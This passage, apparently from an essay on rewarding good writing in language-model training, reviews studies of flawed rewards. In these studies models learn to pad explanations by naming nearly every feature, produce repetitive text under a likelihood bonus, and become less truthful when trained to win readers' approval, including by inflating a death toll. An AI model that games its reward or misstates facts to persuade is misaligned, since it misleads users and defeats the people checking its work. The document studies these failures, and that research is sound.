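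The fall in quality from 3.98 to 1.91 is weaker evidence against the bonus than it looks, because training on the check alone had already lowered quality to 2.16. Most of the drop might have happened without the bonus, which mainly replaced short, empty answers with long, repetitive ones. The last two rows are better evidence. In that version, the bonus goes only to responses whose log-probability falls between two limits. The lower limit is the log-probability of the original model's answer with the formatting instructions, and the upper limit is that of its answer without them. This kept quality at 4.01, while extending the bonus to more probable responses lowered it to 3.51 and made responses longer. Each figure comes from one small model and one judge, but the pattern fits the likelihood trap.

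None of this shows that rewarding the probability of a human reference has the same effect. The two rewards look alike, but the model controls a different part of each. Let $p$ be the fixed probabilities, of the frozen model or of human writers, and let $q$ be those of the policy. The average rewards are

$$\text{own text: } \sum_y q(y) \log p(y) \qquad\qquad \text{human text: } \sum_y p(y) \log q(y)$$

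On the left, the policy chooses which text to write, so it does best by always writing the most probable one. On the right, people have already written the text and the policy only assigns probabilities, so it does best by matching how often people write each text.

A model can't raise the probability of a novelist's chapter by making the chapter repetitive. It can still find phrases to put in its thoughts or plans that make almost any chapter slightly more probable, as Gurung and colleagues' planner did. Exact matching lacks the protection against repetition, because it also favours the most likely option.

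### When an unrewarded quality gets worse

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give a theoretical reason to expect that the qualities a reward leaves out will get worse during training. They model a reward that covers only some of the attributes a person cares about, and work out the conditions under which optimizing it indefinitely makes the overall result arbitrarily bad. For example, if answers are limited to 200 words and the reward counts only how many topics they mention, every word of explanation takes up space that could go to another topic, so the explanations gradually disappear. They also show that results can improve if the person revises the reward as training goes on.

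To show that this happens in practice, researchers need to know the true quality of every output, which is almost never possible with prose. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) uses a task where a program can compute it. A computer system allows or blocks a request by applying rules about ten features, such as the user's role and the type of tool. The model has to explain the decision by naming the features that caused it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can find every minimal set of features that would have been enough to settle the decision.

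The true score combines precision $P$, the share of the named features that matter, with recall $R$, the share of the necessary features that the explanation names:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

with deductions for excessive length or the wrong decision. Suppose three features settled the decision. Naming exactly those three scores 1. Naming eight features including those three gives a precision of 3/8 and a score of 0.55.

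Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the true score as the reward, and then with several flawed rewards. In every run, the program recorded the true score of each output. The model's true score before training was 0.731. Where the table shows two numbers, they come from two runs.

| Reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| True score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Whether the decision is right | 0.714 |
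| Whether the named features are enough to settle it | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall alone | 0.692 |
| True score, but with one rule missing from the program's list | 0.875, 0.840 |
| True score, but with a model judge picking out the named features | 0.865 |

The reward for naming enough features does not penalize naming too many, and the model learned to name nearly everything. In the run where the true score fell to 0.667, this flawed reward reached 0.940. Training on the true score shows that the model could have improved, so in this case precision, the unrewarded quality, did get worse. The drop is more than twice the standard error in both runs.

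Like RPT's reward, the reward for the right decision ignores the reasoning. It soon reached its maximum, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The quality of the explanations didn't change by more than the margin of error. So a quality the reward ignores doesn't always decline, but it seems to when sacrificing it earns more reward. The judge and the incomplete rule list did no harm because they still ranked most explanations in the right order.

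A second implementation with different models and settings gave weaker results. In all ten runs, the reward for naming enough features did worse than the true score, but by 0.017 to 0.096 rather than 0.218, and Arunkumar and colleagues couldn't find out why. These figures compare the two rewards at the end of training, so they don't show that explanations got worse during every run.

The reward for explaining access decisions doesn't penalize extra content, and neither did the reward in Jiang and colleagues' keyword test, which measured only the share of keywords present and led to very long responses. Explaining access decisions is very different from writing an essay, but in both settings, checking only whether the reference's content is present encourages padding.

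### The faults that editors mark

Padding is one of several faults that readers now call *slop*. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 people who work in fields such as writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy to define the word. They sorted the answers into seven kinds of fault:

- low density, or few ideas for the number of words
- irrelevant material
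- false claims
- bias, including a missing point of view where the text needs one
- poor structure, meaning repetition and formulaic sentences
- incoherence
- the wrong tone, including unnatural, wordy or needlessly complex language

Professional copy-editors then marked these faults in news articles and short answers to search queries. All three editors marked as irrelevant a passage about Roman doctors who treated gladiators. All three also marked an article that twice told readers to look for a "secret code" near the sell-by date. People wrote some of the articles, so a hidden human text can contain the same faults.

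All seven kinds of fault made an editor more likely to call the whole text slop. Irrelevance had the strongest association, followed by low density and the wrong tone. A prediction target may not measure any of these three. Word overlap and probability can detect many factual errors when the reference has the fact right, but a response can contain the right facts and surround them with filler. Methods such as RLP and VR-CLI reward a thought or a plan, not the final response, so the model could follow a useful thought or plan with a wordy answer.

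Model judges may miss these qualities too. With the editors' full guide in its prompt, GPT-5 called 8% of the texts slop, against 34% for the editors, and identified only 12% of those they had labelled slop. Its agreement with the editors was 0.01, where 0 is chance, but the editors' pairwise agreement with one another was also low, from −0.12 to 0.11. The editors agreed much better about where the faults were, with 64% to 80% of marked passages overlapping, and GPT-5's marks seldom matched theirs. A grader that points to specific faults therefore has a clearer human standard to learn from than one that gives an overall verdict.

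### Choosing better texts, or better readers

Defenders of prediction targets can argue that human writing contains regularities that no rubric lists. For instance, an essayist knows when to stop explaining, and a model that predicts enough good essays might pick up the habit without anyone describing it. Shaib and colleagues' results give this some support. A simple statistical model that used only grammatical features, such as how sentences branch, predicted the editors' verdicts better than one that used vocabulary or standard quality measures. It scored 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Existing measures could therefore detect something in the sentences beyond the listed faults, though the signal was weak and the margin of error large.

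A model learns such habits by imitating sentences, as it does in ordinary pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, but methods such as RPT, RLP and VR-CLI don't train it to write the author's sentences.

A related reply is that developers can set the standard by choosing the corpus. If ordinary web pages are mediocre, they can train on prize-winning books instead. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) provide the best test of this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked graduates of top American creative writing programmes and several AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Readers then compared pairs of human and AI passages without knowing which was which. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the author's complete works.

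| Readers judging writing quality | AI passage preferred, prompting only | AI passage preferred, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 28 readers with creative writing degrees | 27% | 58% |
| 516 college-educated general readers | 57% | 70% |

The prompting figures come from odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, where 1 means no preference. Fine-tuning raised these to 1.87 and 5.42. It also removed much of what makes AI prose recognizable, reducing the share of AI passages that a detection program flagged from 97% to 3%. The length of an author's collected works made no clear difference, so the choice of text seems to have mattered more than the quantity. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers. In later interviews, many of the writers said that the value of writing lies in the process and the intention behind it, which no reward based on the finished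 text could measure.

This is strong evidence that models can learn good style from good texts. The earlier results with novels don't contradict it, since Gurung and Lapata fine-tuned a much smaller model that ended up repeating itself. But the method was ordinary fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. The prompts specified the content in detail, so the models didn't have to decide what to write about, and 450 words is too short to test structure. The human writers were also imitating someone else's voice, so they may not have done their best work.

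Choosing the corpus still requires someone to judge quality. For these 50 authors, prize juries, critics and editors had already done so. Judging the books once takes less work than judging every output, but this works only where such a collection exists. Training on prize-winning novels also won't teach a model to admit that it doesn't know a date or to notice that someone has no oven.

Predicting readers' reactions might reward those qualities more directly, because a good reviewer can praise an unexpected plot or an answer that improves on the textbook. A model could predict what reviewers would say about its own chapter, instead of predicting the next chapter, and learn to write chapters that get better reviews.

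In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tried something close to this with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts based on real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles. For each task, GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 readers, who compared two versions, explained their thoughts and picked a winner. One training method taught the model to write like the winners. The other also taught it to predict the readers' thoughts. GPT-4o then checked the messages against the source material.

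| Messages with the fault (%) | Before training | Winners only | Winners and readers' thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales, Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Misrepresentation in sales, Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections, Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Disinformation in elections, Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation on social media, Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
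| Disinformation on social media, Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Readers preferred the trained models' messages in every task, though Qwen's gain in sales was tiny. The messages also became less truthful in five of the six pairings of model and task. Truthfulness fell most in Qwen's social media posts, and one trained model inflated the number of deaths in a news story. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so a loss of truthfulness isn't inevitable. Training models to predict readers' thoughts isn't clearly the cause, because training on the winning messages alone had similar effects.

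These readers were simulated, but real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons. The more likely weakness is that the readers knew too little. Someone who sees only a post can't tell that it exaggerates the death toll, so their reaction can't reward accuracy. Readers who had the original article, or who had followed a piece of advice and seen how it turned out, would give more useful reactions. Those reactions are scarce and slow to collect, which is also why hidden text was attractive.
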